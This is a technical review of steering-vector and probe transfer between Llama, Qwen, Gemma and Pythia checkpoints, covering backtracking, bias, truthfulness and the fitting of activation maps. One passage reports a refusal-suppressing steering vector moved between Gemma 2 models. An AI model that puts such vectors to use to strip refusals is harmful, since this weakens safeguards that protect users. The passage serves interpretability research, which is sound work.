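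A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by distillation, fine-tuning base Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the output of R1, a much larger DeepSeek model. The distilled model often backtracks, dropping one line of reasoning and starting another, typically with the word "Wait".

### A backtracking vector from the base model

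Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, collected the distilled model's chains of thought on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label the sentences that backtracked. They ran this text through both the base model and the distilled model, and computed a vector from each:

v = mean(h shortly before backtracking) − mean(h across the whole dataset)

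Of several token windows tried for the first average, the best at layer 10 of the distilled model ran from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from this window steered better than vectors from the backtracking itself. The early window also keeps the word "Wait" out of the vector.

Ward and colleagues repeated the extraction at all 32 layers, and the vectors from both models worked best around layer 10. At that layer, the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. In the distilled model, the base model's vector produced about as many backtracking words as the distilled model's own vector. In the base model, neither vector produced any backtracking.

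This design avoids several faults of the refusal experiment. Both models processed the same text, both vectors came from the same layer and positions, and each vector was tested in both models. The distilled model's vector also failed in the base model, so poor extraction from the base model cannot explain the failure there. However, the same steering strength could have been weaker relative to the base model's activations, because Ward and colleagues give strengths such as 4, 8 and 12 without activation norms.

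### Keywords, noise and borrowed text

The experiment measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". To check this measure, Ward and colleagues compared the presence of these words with GPT-4o's labels on the distilled model's sentences. GPT-4o labelled 63 per cent of the sentences containing either word as backtracking without steering, but only 48 per cent at a steering strength of 12. The share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contained either word was about the same with and without steering.

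Steering therefore inflates the keyword count, but not by enough to explain a large effect. If the count rose tenfold, the backtracking labelled by GPT-4o would still rise more than sevenfold. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, such as labelling some backtracking as an expression of uncertainty. When the researchers judged the sentences themselves, they accepted about 83 per cent of the keyword matches as backtracking.

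Relying on keywords is a bigger problem in the base model, which may correct itself without writing "wait" or "hmm". A sentence such as "Actually, that can't be right" would not count as backtracking. The result shows only that neither vector makes the base model write those keywords, not that the model fails to reconsider. Using GPT-4o to label the base model's steered text would help show whether it reconsiders in other words.

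Adding Gaussian noise to the distilled model's activations noticeably increased its use of "Wait", and the text still seemed coherent to the researchers. Distillation may have trained the model to backtrack when its reasoning falters, in which case any disturbance could trigger backtracking. Researchers should therefore subtract the effect of noise from the effect of steering before attributing the remainder to the vector's direction.

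The backtracking vector clearly outperformed noise, so disturbance explains only part of its effect. It also outperformed vectors that Ward and colleagues extracted from sentences making deductions and from sentences setting up the problem. Like shuffled-label vectors, these are stricter controls than noise. In another control, multiplying each activation by a constant, which changes only its length, had much less effect than the backtracking vector. This suggests that a change in length alone doesn't explain the vector's effect.

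A harder objection is that the base model was processing chains of thought that another model had written, and the sentence before a "Wait" may already express doubt. In one published example, the distilled model writes about unfolding a cube to find the shortest path along its edges, adds that this might complicate things, and then writes "wait". Any competent language model could represent the doubt in that remark. The base vector may therefore encode a property of the text rather than a state that arises when the base model solves a problem itself.

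The shared text could also account for part of the 0.74 cosine. Extracting a new base vector from human-written solutions that contain corrections would test this. If that vector also made the distilled model backtrack, the result would depend less on the distilled model's style. A less likely explanation is that the unfamiliar text simply made the base model's activations abnormal, because an arbitrary abnormality probably wouldn't yield a vector that works about as well as the native one.

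### What the direction may represent

A vector could make the model write "Wait" more often by directly raising that word's output probability, as the last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math did with "To". Ward and colleagues checked this by multiplying their vectors by the matrix that converts final activations into word scores. The base vector from layer 10 did not significantly favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers favoured them but steered less well. The layer-10 vector must therefore work mainly through the computations in later layers.

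The direction was a poor detector of backtracking. Activations had a positive component along it throughout the text, often where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without one. Steering with it worked only at moderate strengths, not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals contributing to backtracking and may represent a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

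Confidence is a plausible candidate for that concept. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines points where a model proposes an answer partway through its chain of thought. In every model tested, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows at least half the time, and steering along a confidence direction changes the probability of those words. A base model could represent low confidence in a passage without having learned to write "Wait" in response. Measuring the cosine between the confidence and backtracking directions in the same model would be an easy way to test this idea.

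### Present in the activations or used by the model

A model can represent something without acting on it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines three levels of evidence. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new inputs of the kind used in training. It is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after researchers alter the inputs in ways that change the property. It is steerable if shifting the activation until the probe reads the property's altered value makes the model act as it would on the altered input.

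In base Llama, the evidence for the backtracking direction is mostly of the weakest kind, a difference in average activations before backtracking. Steering along this difference does not make the base model backtrack, but it does have that effect in the distilled model, even though the direction is a poor detector of backtracking there. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed an existing representation by connecting it to a response the base model lacked.

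The evidence supports part of that claim: the distilled model's later layers respond to a direction available in the base model. Ward and colleagues did not ablate the direction, so they did not test whether the distilled model's ordinary backtracking depends on it. They also examined only one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

### The cognitive-bias direction

In the 2026 workshop paper *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found almost the reverse in the same distilled model. They wrote 470 questions covering 11 cognitive biases, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). Each question was designed to elicit a biased answer, called the lure. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the lure 33.2 per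 cent of the time and the distilled model 25.5 per cent.

They steered with the direction of a linear probe fitted to activations from before the reply begins. This worked well in Instruct on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. The lure rate rose steadily from 31 per cent at a coefficient of +5 to 69 per cent at −5, a range of 37.5 percentage points, and all outputs were coherent.

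In the distilled model, the same protocol gave small fluctuations with no consistent direction. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, and report a range of 5.0 points over the full sweep at layer 31. The published percentages would fit a test of 80 questions. Five points would then be four questions, which could easily be chance. An effect as large as the one in Instruct would have been obvious.

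The two experiments differ in more than their results.

| | Backtracking | Cognitive bias |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | Base Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Relation to the distilled model | Its parent | A sibling from the same base model |
| Direction | Difference of means | Weights of a linear probe |
| Where it came from | Within the chain of thought | Before the reply begins |
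| Outcome | Words in the chain of thought | The final answer |
| Effect in the distilled model | Similar to the native vector's | No stable response |

The two results do not contradict each other, because a model can respond to one direction and not to another. The tests also measure different outcomes, which could matter a great deal. A vector can produce a "Wait" by changing only the next few words, but a push towards a biased answer has to last through a long chain of thought in which the model may recalculate the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with refusal, where chain of thought disrupts simple steering.

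### Copied or fitted again?

Whether Liu and Sreedhar copied the probe direction from Instruct or fitted a new one to the distilled model matters, but their abstract is ambiguous. They write that a direction that controls Instruct "does not transfer cleanly" to its sibling, which sounds like copying. But they also write that they steered the distilled model at "its probe peak", which implies a probe trained on that model's own activations. They probably fitted a new one, since they compared the two models under "the same protocol".

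If the researchers fitted a new probe, the experiment tests whether the method works in another model, not whether a particular vector does. The direction that failed would then be native to the distilled model, so its failure cannot show that distillation destroyed the direction used by Instruct. If they copied the vector from Instruct, it may have failed because the coordinates changed, and the test would still need a working native vector as a reference.

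Instruct and the distilled model were trained separately from the same base model, so even a clear failure of Instruct's direction to steer the distilled model would not establish that distillation removed something. The direction could have developed only during Instruct's post-training. Testing the base model as well would show whether the distilled model started with it.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies another reasoning family, is explicit about copying vectors between models. It states that it extracted vectors from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and applied the same vectors, without extracting them again, to two other reasoning models of that size.

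### Why a fixed scale leaves false failure open

Liu and Sreedhar used a probe direction at a fixed unit scale. If the coefficient α multiplies a vector of length 1, then α = 5 adds a vector of length 5 regardless of the activation's size. The added vector could therefore be too small relative to the activations in the distilled model, even if it was large enough in Instruct.

The choice of layers makes this more serious, because a unit-scale vector is likely to have little effect at layer 31. That is the last or second-to-last layer of a 32-layer model, where activation norms are usually large and little computation remains. The other candidate layers may have been fairer tests.

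A seemingly reasonable coefficient can be small relative to the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests doses of 5, 10, 20 and 40 along a fitted truth direction and finds no ordered response. The largest dose was only 8.6 per cent of the median activation norm at that layer, which implies a median of about 465, and the smallest was about 1 per cent. The study therefore went on to test larger doses.

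Scale may not be the explanation in Llama, however. Instruct and the distilled model come from the same base model, so their activation norms at the same layer could be similar. If they are, a coefficient of 5 that works in Instruct should not be far too small in the distilled model. Measuring both norms would test this.

Liu and Sreedhar ran further diagnostic interventions, which also had no effect on the answers. But these interventions hardly changed the model's predictions on the prompt, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) close to zero. Their failure to change the answers therefore means little.

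Other work shows that linear steering can change the distilled Llama's behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, extracted vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and other habits from this model and applied them at layer 12. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting the vector reduced it.

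They gave each vector the same length as the model's average activation vector. Adding such a vector to a perpendicular activation of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees. This is a strong push, though its relative strength varies, because the average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the vectors. For example, two perpendicular activations of length 10 have an average of length 7.1. The experiment changed reasoning habits and not final answers, so it doesn't prove that a larger dose would have changed the distilled model's biases, but it does make a larger dose worth testing.

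*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) sets the steering strength by testing increasing values for coherence, and compares the vector with random directions of equal size. Doing this separately in Instruct and the distilled model would show whether either could stay coherent under stronger steering. Comparing their full response curves would still require relative strengths.

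### A probe may find the wrong direction

Even at the right strength, a probe direction can be a poor steering vector. Probe training picks out directions that separate the classes reliably, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose two kinds of question differ by 3 units along direction A, which the model uses, and by 1 unit along direction B, which it doesn't use. Activations vary independently along the two, with a standard deviation of 10 along A and 1 along B.

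Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, divides each difference by the variance. It gives A a weight of 3/100, or 0.03, and B a weight of 1. The resulting direction has a cosine of only 0.03 with A, so steering along it would hardly affect the behaviour. The difference of means has a cosine of 0.95 with A. In this invented case, the model acts on the decodable distinction, but steering with the probe would suggest that it does not.

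The same kind of probe worked in Instruct, so such probes don't always have this weakness. But distillation could have changed which direction separates the questions most reliably. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that probes could predict early in a chain of thought whether the final answer would be correct, but warns that the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering. Trying a difference-of-means direction in the distilled model would be an easy check.

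Some representations may be hard to steer with any fixed vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors on medical questions and found that 88 per cent of the signal separating the contrasted cases was shared with computations the task needed. Erasing the concept reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question was unrelated to how much steering helped (correlation −0.002), so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where steering will work.

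Liu and Sreedhar rightly conclude only that a fixed probe direction can steer Instruct but fail to give comparable control of the distilled model, even though the bias distinction remains decodable. They do not rule out calibrated steering that changes during generation, steering at more layers, sparse autoencoder features or nonlinear methods. Their result is evidence against one steering method and leaves open whether the distilled model uses a representation of bias.

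### Qwen-3's thinking template

Liu and Sreedhar also tested Qwen-3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. The chat template switches between these modes, and the weights stay the same. When a user turns thinking off, the template inserts an empty reasoning section, so the answer begins after different tokens. The activation patterns Liu and Sreedhar measured did not transfer between the two modes.

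The weights stayed fixed, as with Pinto's chat and agent prompts, so training cannot explain the mismatch. Comparing Instruct with the distilled Llama, however, changes the format as well as the weights, because the two models have different chat templates. This problem is especially likely to affect a probe fitted at the last position before the reply, where the templates differ.

A linear classifier also separated the classes better at some points in the chain of thought than at others. Static steering adds the same vector throughout, but a direction found before the model starts reasoning may not suit an activation hundreds of tokens later. Liu and Sreedhar treat these findings as diagnostics. They do not claim to have found a template-independent bias direction or separate stages of reasoning that cause the answer.

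### Vectors trained inside the base model

Researchers can also look for reasoning mechanisms in a base model without copying anything from its successor. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrid systems in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model decides when to steer it. In the 2026 revision of the method, a small sparse autoencoder first sorts the reasoning model's sentences into categories, such as restating the question or doing arithmetic.

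The base model then processes the reasoning model's text. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's actual token, training adjusts a vector for the relevant category and a small network that sets its strength:

h′ = h + α(h, c) × V_c

Here c is the category, V_c is its vector, and α(h, c) is the strength chosen for that activation. The base model's weights do not change. The reasoning model processes the text as it is generated, and its activations determine the category. The base model receives a plain question-and-answer prompt, so the reasoning style can't come from a chat template.

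The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes. For base Llama 3.1 8B and the distilled model, this score changed greatly between the two versions of the paper.

| Version | Maths benchmark | Base | Hybrid | Distilled | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GSM8K | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| Revised | GSM8K | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3.4% |
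| Revised | MATH500 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| Revised | Hendrycks-MATH | 30.2% | 26.6% | 95.8% | −5.5% |

The earlier version also used a general vector to capture features common to whole chains of thought, such as writing in the first person, so some of its gain may have come from a change in style. The scores for the unsteered models also differ between the versions, so no single change in method can explain the reversal. The early figure should not count as evidence that base Llama already had most of the distilled model's reasoning ability.

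The revised method worked much better with four models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a Qwen2.5 base, where the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average. The most informative comparison is between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the hybrid closed 93.6 per cent of the gap to the model trained with reinforcement learning, but only 31.8 per cent of the gap to the distilled model.

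Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the claim about reinforcement learning and show that the trained directions mattered. The full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap in both pairs, random categories closed 20 to 28 per cent, and random vectors of equal length made the hybrids worse than their base models.

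The failure in Llama is harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, it could reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. The average coefficient for the Llama pair was only about 0.25, compared with about 11 for the largest reinforcement-learning pair on GSM8K. A small coefficient doesn't necessarily mean the steering was weak, though, because training also sets the vectors' lengths.

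The Llama result also provides little evidence about backtracking, because the most common interventions were restating the question and doing calculations. Self-correction appeared in a hybrid built on Qwen2.5-32B, which wrote that its first result seemed to be an underestimate, checked it and found the correct answer. The published excerpt contains no "wait" or "hmm", so Ward and colleagues' keyword count would not have included it.

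Success with trained vectors shows that a base model's later layers can produce useful reasoning steps when the right vector is added at the right time, but it does not show that a direction persisted through training. This test did not move a vector between checkpoints. The optimiser could find any direction that made the reasoning model's tokens more likely, so the reasoning model may use a different direction for the same step. The reasoning model also supplies information during generation by selecting what kind of step comes next.

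The same limit applies to *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, in which Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer in four frozen base models and, in several cases, matched or exceeded the accuracy of fully tuned versions. They take this as support for the view that the reasoning skills already exist in the base model. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, however, one vector per layer adds up to 131,072 trainable numbers. That is tiny compared with eight billion weights, but it leaves some room for training to add a response as well as uncover one.

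A persistence test would rescale each trained vector from the base model to the reasoning model's activation norm and add it to the reasoning model. It would then ablate the same direction and check whether the reasoning model performs the corresponding kind of step less often. Ward and colleagues have already shown that adding a base-model vector increases backtracking in the distilled Llama. Ablating that vector would show whether the model relies on the direction without steering.

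## Learned linear and affine maps between activation spaces

If a vector fails in another checkpoint at every layer and strength, training may have moved the direction to other coordinates. Researchers can look for the moved direction by fitting a map from the source's activations to the target's. Such maps often let a vector from one model steer another, but success is harder to interpret because a flexible map can produce a working vector from a source that never had the mechanism.

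### Fitting a map

After pairing a layer of the source with a layer of the target, the researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations at the same tokens. The map predicts each target activation, h_T, from the matching source activation, h_S:

h_T ≈ A h_S + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a constant shift. A map with a shift is affine, and one without it is linear. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit the map, chooses the A and b that minimise

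Σ ‖h_T − A h_S − b‖² + λ × (the sum of the squared entries of A)

The first term is the prediction error over all pairs. The second penalises large weights, so the map relies less on chance patterns in the text. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one whose map predicts best on held-out text. The best shift is the target's average activation minus A times the source's average activation.

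Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used one activation from each of 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text and chose λ on another 3,200 pieces. They did not select or label the text for the concepts they later moved.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained maps in both directions together, using nearly every token in 180,000 samples of web text. They added a penalty for when converting an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

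### Moving a steering vector

Because a steering vector is a difference between activations, the shift cancels:

(A h₁ + b) − (A h₀ + b) = A(h₁ − h₀)

The target's vector is therefore A times the source's vector, with no shift added. The researcher then rescales it to the target's activation norm, as with a copied vector.

Chen and colleagues leave out the shift b, as do Sadeghi and Becker. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses Av + b as the target's vector, which adds the same b to every vector moved, whatever the trait.

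The damage depends on how long b is. Suppose Av has length 10 and b has length 30, at right angles to it. Av + b then has a cosine of only 0.32 with Av, and the mapped vectors for two unrelated traits would have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Reversing the source vector would no longer reverse the mapped one. Av + b and −Av + b have a cosine of 0.8, so vectors towards and away from refusal would push the target in much the same direction.

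Bello and colleagues still obtained vectors that steered the target as intended, so the shift may have been small in their maps. Steering the target with b alone would show how much it contributes.

### Moving a probe

Probes need a different rule from steering vectors because they read activations rather than change them. Suppose two models represent the same two features, but the first feature is ten times as large in the target model. A source activation of (3, 2) then corresponds to a target activation of (30, 2).

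A probe with weights (1, 1) gives the source activation a score of 5. The weights must be (0.1, 1) to give the target activation the same score. Applying A to the probe would produce the weights (10, 1) and a score of 302, nearly all of it from the first feature. But applying A is correct for a steering vector of (1, 1), which becomes (10, 1), because adding 1 to the first feature in the source corresponds to adding 10 in the target.

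The general rule uses a reverse map, which predicts the source's activations from the target's. If h_S ≈ C h_T + d, a source probe with weights w gives

w·h_S ≈ (Cᵀw)·h_T + w·d

The probe's weights in the target are Cᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·d only moves the threshold. For a pure rotation, the transpose of the reverse map is the forward map, so applying the forward map to w gives the same weights, and a researcher who confuses the two methods will not notice.

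A sparse autoencoder's encoder follows the rule for probes, and its decoder directions follow the rule for steering vectors. Chen and colleagues moved a sparse autoencoder from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model this way without further training, and the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21 to 42 per cent.

Sadeghi and Becker deliberately tested the wrong rules alongside the correct ones. Probes moved into Gemma 3 kept 86 to 91 per cent of the native probe's performance above chance with the correct rule, but only −10 to 17 per cent with the rule for steering vectors. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma 3 had 62 to 81 per cent of the native effect with the correct rule, but only −13 to 7 per cent with the rule for probes. Using the wrong rule can therefore easily make a transfer appear to fail when it would work with the correct one.

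### From small models to large ones

Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. They extracted each vector from 100 pairs of translated sentences and moved it between the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They counted how often the steered model answered 163 English prompts in the intended language. Without steering, the model did so at most 1 per cent of the time.

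| Language | Gemma 2 9B with its own vector | Gemma 2 9B with the 2B model's vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Across all 20 languages, the native vectors worked 32 per cent of the time and the transferred ones 22 per cent, but hardly any single language was close to these averages. The transferred vectors worked more than half the time in six languages, 31 per cent of the time in Swedish, 14 per cent in Danish, and almost never in the other twelve.

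The native results for French and Italian are suspicious. The 9B model's own vectors worked at most 9 per cent of the time for nine consecutive languages in the published list, from French to Romanian. The 2B model's own vectors worked 23 to 83 per cent of the time for the same languages. The 9B model's low rates seem more likely to come from a fault in extracting or tuning its vectors than from an inability to write French.

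This affects the summary score, which divides the transferred effect by the native effect and caps the result at 1. In the transfer from 2B to 9B, the native vector almost always failed for every language with a score of 1. German, the clearest real success, scores slightly below 1.

The text used to fit the map may explain many of the failures. Chen and colleagues found that vectors for languages common in web text transferred better. They fitted the map on English-dominated web text, which contains little Czech or Bulgarian, so the regression had few examples of where the target model represents those languages. A vector could therefore fail to transfer even if both models represent its language well.

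Chat templates cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues also fitted a map between the instruction-tuned versions of the two models and moved vectors for format instructions like those of Stolfo and colleagues. The results were weaker, and no transferred vector beat the native one. They suspect that this happened because they extracted the vectors after template tokens, which they had left out when they excluded special tokens from the fit.

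Bello and colleagues included chat data when fitting maps for instruction-tuned models. They moved a refusal-suppressing vector in both directions between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and report that it had the same effect as the native vector. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmless, and successful steering lowered the harmlessness score. Incoherent text would probably count as harmless, so it is unlikely to have produced a false success. But each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, with a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so a moderate difference between the two vectors could have gone unnoticed.

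Their other test used multiple-choice questions about a range of behaviours. At each steering strength, they compared the 9B model's preferences under the native and transferred vectors, and found high correlations on most tasks. This test is too easy to pass. At a strength of zero, both conditions use the same unsteered model, so the correlation is 1. At low strengths, it stays high because some questions favour one answer regardless of the vector. Repeating the test with a random vector of equal length would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

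Sadeghi and Becker provide a better comparison, although their models come from different families rather than one family in different sizes. They scaled each vector to change next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so no vector could score higher just by disturbing the model more. The table gives the performance of the transferred directions as a percentage of that of the target's own directions.

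| Source and target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness vector | Sentiment probe | Sentiment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from the probe score, which can barely rise once a probe is nearly perfect. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than the vectors in nine cases. All 12 results come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model could affect many of them.

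The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, explaining 13 to 47 per cent of the variance, compared with 48 to 70 per cent on neutral text. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

A mapped vector can work without resembling the native one. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped sentiment vectors into Gemma, the mapped vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had about 70 per cent of its effect. Gemma's own vector was a poor reference. It barely separated positive from negative reviews when used as a probe, so most of its length probably lay along directions unrelated to sentiment.

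### Checkpoints with a shared base

Most of this evidence concerns different models rather than checkpoints of the same model. Moving vectors between separately trained models requires some map, but this may not be true for checkpoints that descend from the same weights.

In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) tested this on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Math version trained from it. One method copied a sentiment vector unchanged, and the others transformed it with maps fitted on Wikipedia text. A permutation reorders the coordinates, a signed permutation can also flip their signs, and a rotation can mix them. The table shows how much each vector changed the model's preference for one answer over another, measured in log-probability.

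| Direction of transfer | Copied unchanged | Permutation | Signed permutation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Math | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Math to Base | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The copied vector worked in both directions. The rotation did 14 per cent better than the copied vector in one direction and 15 per cent worse in the other, so there is no consistent reason here to fit a map. The experiment covers only one trait and one pair of checkpoints.

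Other evidence from the same models supports copying vectors without a map. When Sweeney matched coordinates by their activations, 96.2 per cent of those in the base model matched the coordinate with the same number in Math, and all of them did between the base and Instruct versions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model also reconstructed Math's activations better without a map (normalised error 0.67) than after the rotation (1.12).

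The rotation can do poorly even though leaving the activations unchanged is itself a rotation and was among the options for the fit. The fit minimises error only on its own text and by its own measure, so it can worsen the match on other text or along the directions that matter for a dictionary.

Sweeney also measured directly how often fitted maps go wrong. At the start of nine fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney renumbered the coordinates, flipped some signs, and recorded the changes. After 1,500 steps, matching the final checkpoints of two runs recovered only 60 per cent of the correct correspondences on average. Chaining matches between checkpoints two steps apart recovered 91 per cent. The recorded changes were still correct, because fine-tuning does not renumber coordinates.

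When maps are chained across checkpoints, an error at one step affects every later one. In one run of Llama 3.2 1B, the matching was perfect at 728 of the 750 steps, but two bad steps left less than 1 per cent of the final correspondences correct. A researcher who follows a vector through many checkpoints should therefore compare the chained map with simply copying the vector.

Copying a vector unchanged is a less safe default when most of pretraining separates the two checkpoints. McCann needed a rotation to reuse a dictionary between an early and a late Pythia checkpoint, though that experiment tested reconstruction, not steering.

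### A ladder of maps

The simplest map that works indicates how much training changed the activations. The table lists four kinds of map in order of flexibility, for two models with 4,096-dimensional activations.

| Map | Free numbers | What it implies if no simpler map works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (copying) | 0 | The direction kept its coordinates |
| One scale factor | 1 | Only the size of the activations changed |
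| Rotation | About 8.4 million | The coordinates turned, but angles between directions stayed the same |
| Full affine map | About 16.8 million | The features may have changed relative to each other, or the map may have built the direction |

Steering experiments usually rescale every vector to the target's norm, which already accounts for the single scale factor. It matters more whether the vector also needs a rotation or a full affine map.

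A rotation preserves the angle between any two vectors. If the vectors for evil and impoliteness have a cosine of 0.6 in the source, a rotation cannot make it 0.2 in the target. Researchers can test whether training rotated the activation space by extracting several native vectors from each checkpoint and comparing the two sets of pairwise angles. If the angles match, a rotation plausibly describes what training did; otherwise, training changed more than the coordinates.

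For any two vectors of equal length, some rotation turns one into the other, so a rotation fitted to make a particular vector work would prove nothing. A rotation's success is informative only if the researcher fitted it on text unrelated to the trait.

Sweeney compared four ways of mapping activations between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs. On held-out text, copying the activations gave an R² of −0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A signed permutation gave −0.72, a rotation 0.15 and ridge regression 0.47. The models' coordinates were therefore too unrelated for copying to work, and a rotation captured only part of what ridge regression could predict.

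Moving probes may require a less flexible map than these figures suggest. In 10 of the 12 cases Sadeghi and Becker tested, a rotation moved probes about as well as the ridge map did. They did not steer with the rotation, so the result may not hold for steering vectors.

Checkpoint studies should test every map on the same new prompts and report all the results. If copying gives 70 per cent of the native effect and an affine map gives 75, the affine map adds little to the case for persistence. But if only the affine map works, the case depends entirely on how the researcher fitted the map.

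### How a map can fake persistence

The matrix for two models of width 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights, or 4,096 for each target coordinate. With 12,800 texts and one activation per text, the amount Sadeghi and Becker used, there are only about three examples for each of a coordinate's weights, so the fit needs the ridge penalty.

The main problem is that regression uses whatever in the source predicts the target, whether or not the two models compute it in the same way. A larger dataset would not solve this. Suppose a base model represents whether a text is about crime but has no tendency to refuse, while its post-trained version represents the topic and also has a refusal direction. On the text used to fit the map, the refusal signal averages 0.8 when the topic signal is 1.

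The best linear prediction then maps a unit vector along the base model's crime direction to a vector with components of 1 along the target's crime direction and 0.8 along its refusal direction. The mapped vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the refusal direction and could well make the target refuse. The base model never had a refusal direction, and the map learned the link between crime and refusal from the target. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the base model had a refusal direction that survived post-training.

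Fitting the map on neutral text reduces this risk because refusal signals should be weak there, but some risk remains because ordinary web text also discusses crime. Adding chat data, as Bello and colleagues did, helps the map handle templates but also gives it more chances to learn such links.

The risk is greatest when researchers fit the map on the prompts they used to extract the vector. Suppose they have 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. With 256 pairs of activations and 4,096 coordinates, an affine map without a penalty can normally match every pair exactly. It then also matches the mean of each class, so it turns the source's difference of means into the target's native vector. This would happen even if the source activations were random numbers, and the steering test would succeed by construction.

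Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) may have run part of this risk in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained its maps on the same data it used to derive the steering vectors. The team mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, which can be more flexible than an affine map, and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. Those results suggest that the affine maps did not simply reproduce the native vectors, but controls would be needed to determine how much the autoencoder itself contributed to the transferred vectors.

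As one such control, Sadeghi and Becker randomly shuffled the source's labels, mapped the resulting vectors and measured their cosines with the target's native vector. In the pair of models where chance agreement was highest, the 95th percentile of these cosines was 0.66. A cosine of 0.6 with the native vector, which looks high in thousands of dimensions, could therefore have come from the map and the texts alone. The vectors from the real labels exceeded the level for shuffled labels in 10 of the 12 cases.

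A stricter control would start from a vector that has already failed the ablation test in its source model, such as the refusal vector from base Llama 3.1 8B. If a map turned that vector into one that controlled refusal in Instruct, the result would be better evidence about the map than about the base model. Researchers could also fit a map from a copy of the source model with random weights. Any steering effect that remains with this map cannot be evidence that a mechanism persisted.

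### A map that fitted well and failed in use

Even when a map fits closely, the target model may not be able to use the converted activations. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) fits a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and tests whether the larger model can answer questions using activations converted from the smaller one.

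The test had 396 questions that required combining several facts from a short passage. Both models read the same passage and question. Zhang and Xin replaced the larger model's activations at layer 16 with converted activations from layer 8 of the smaller model, then let the larger model write an answer. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

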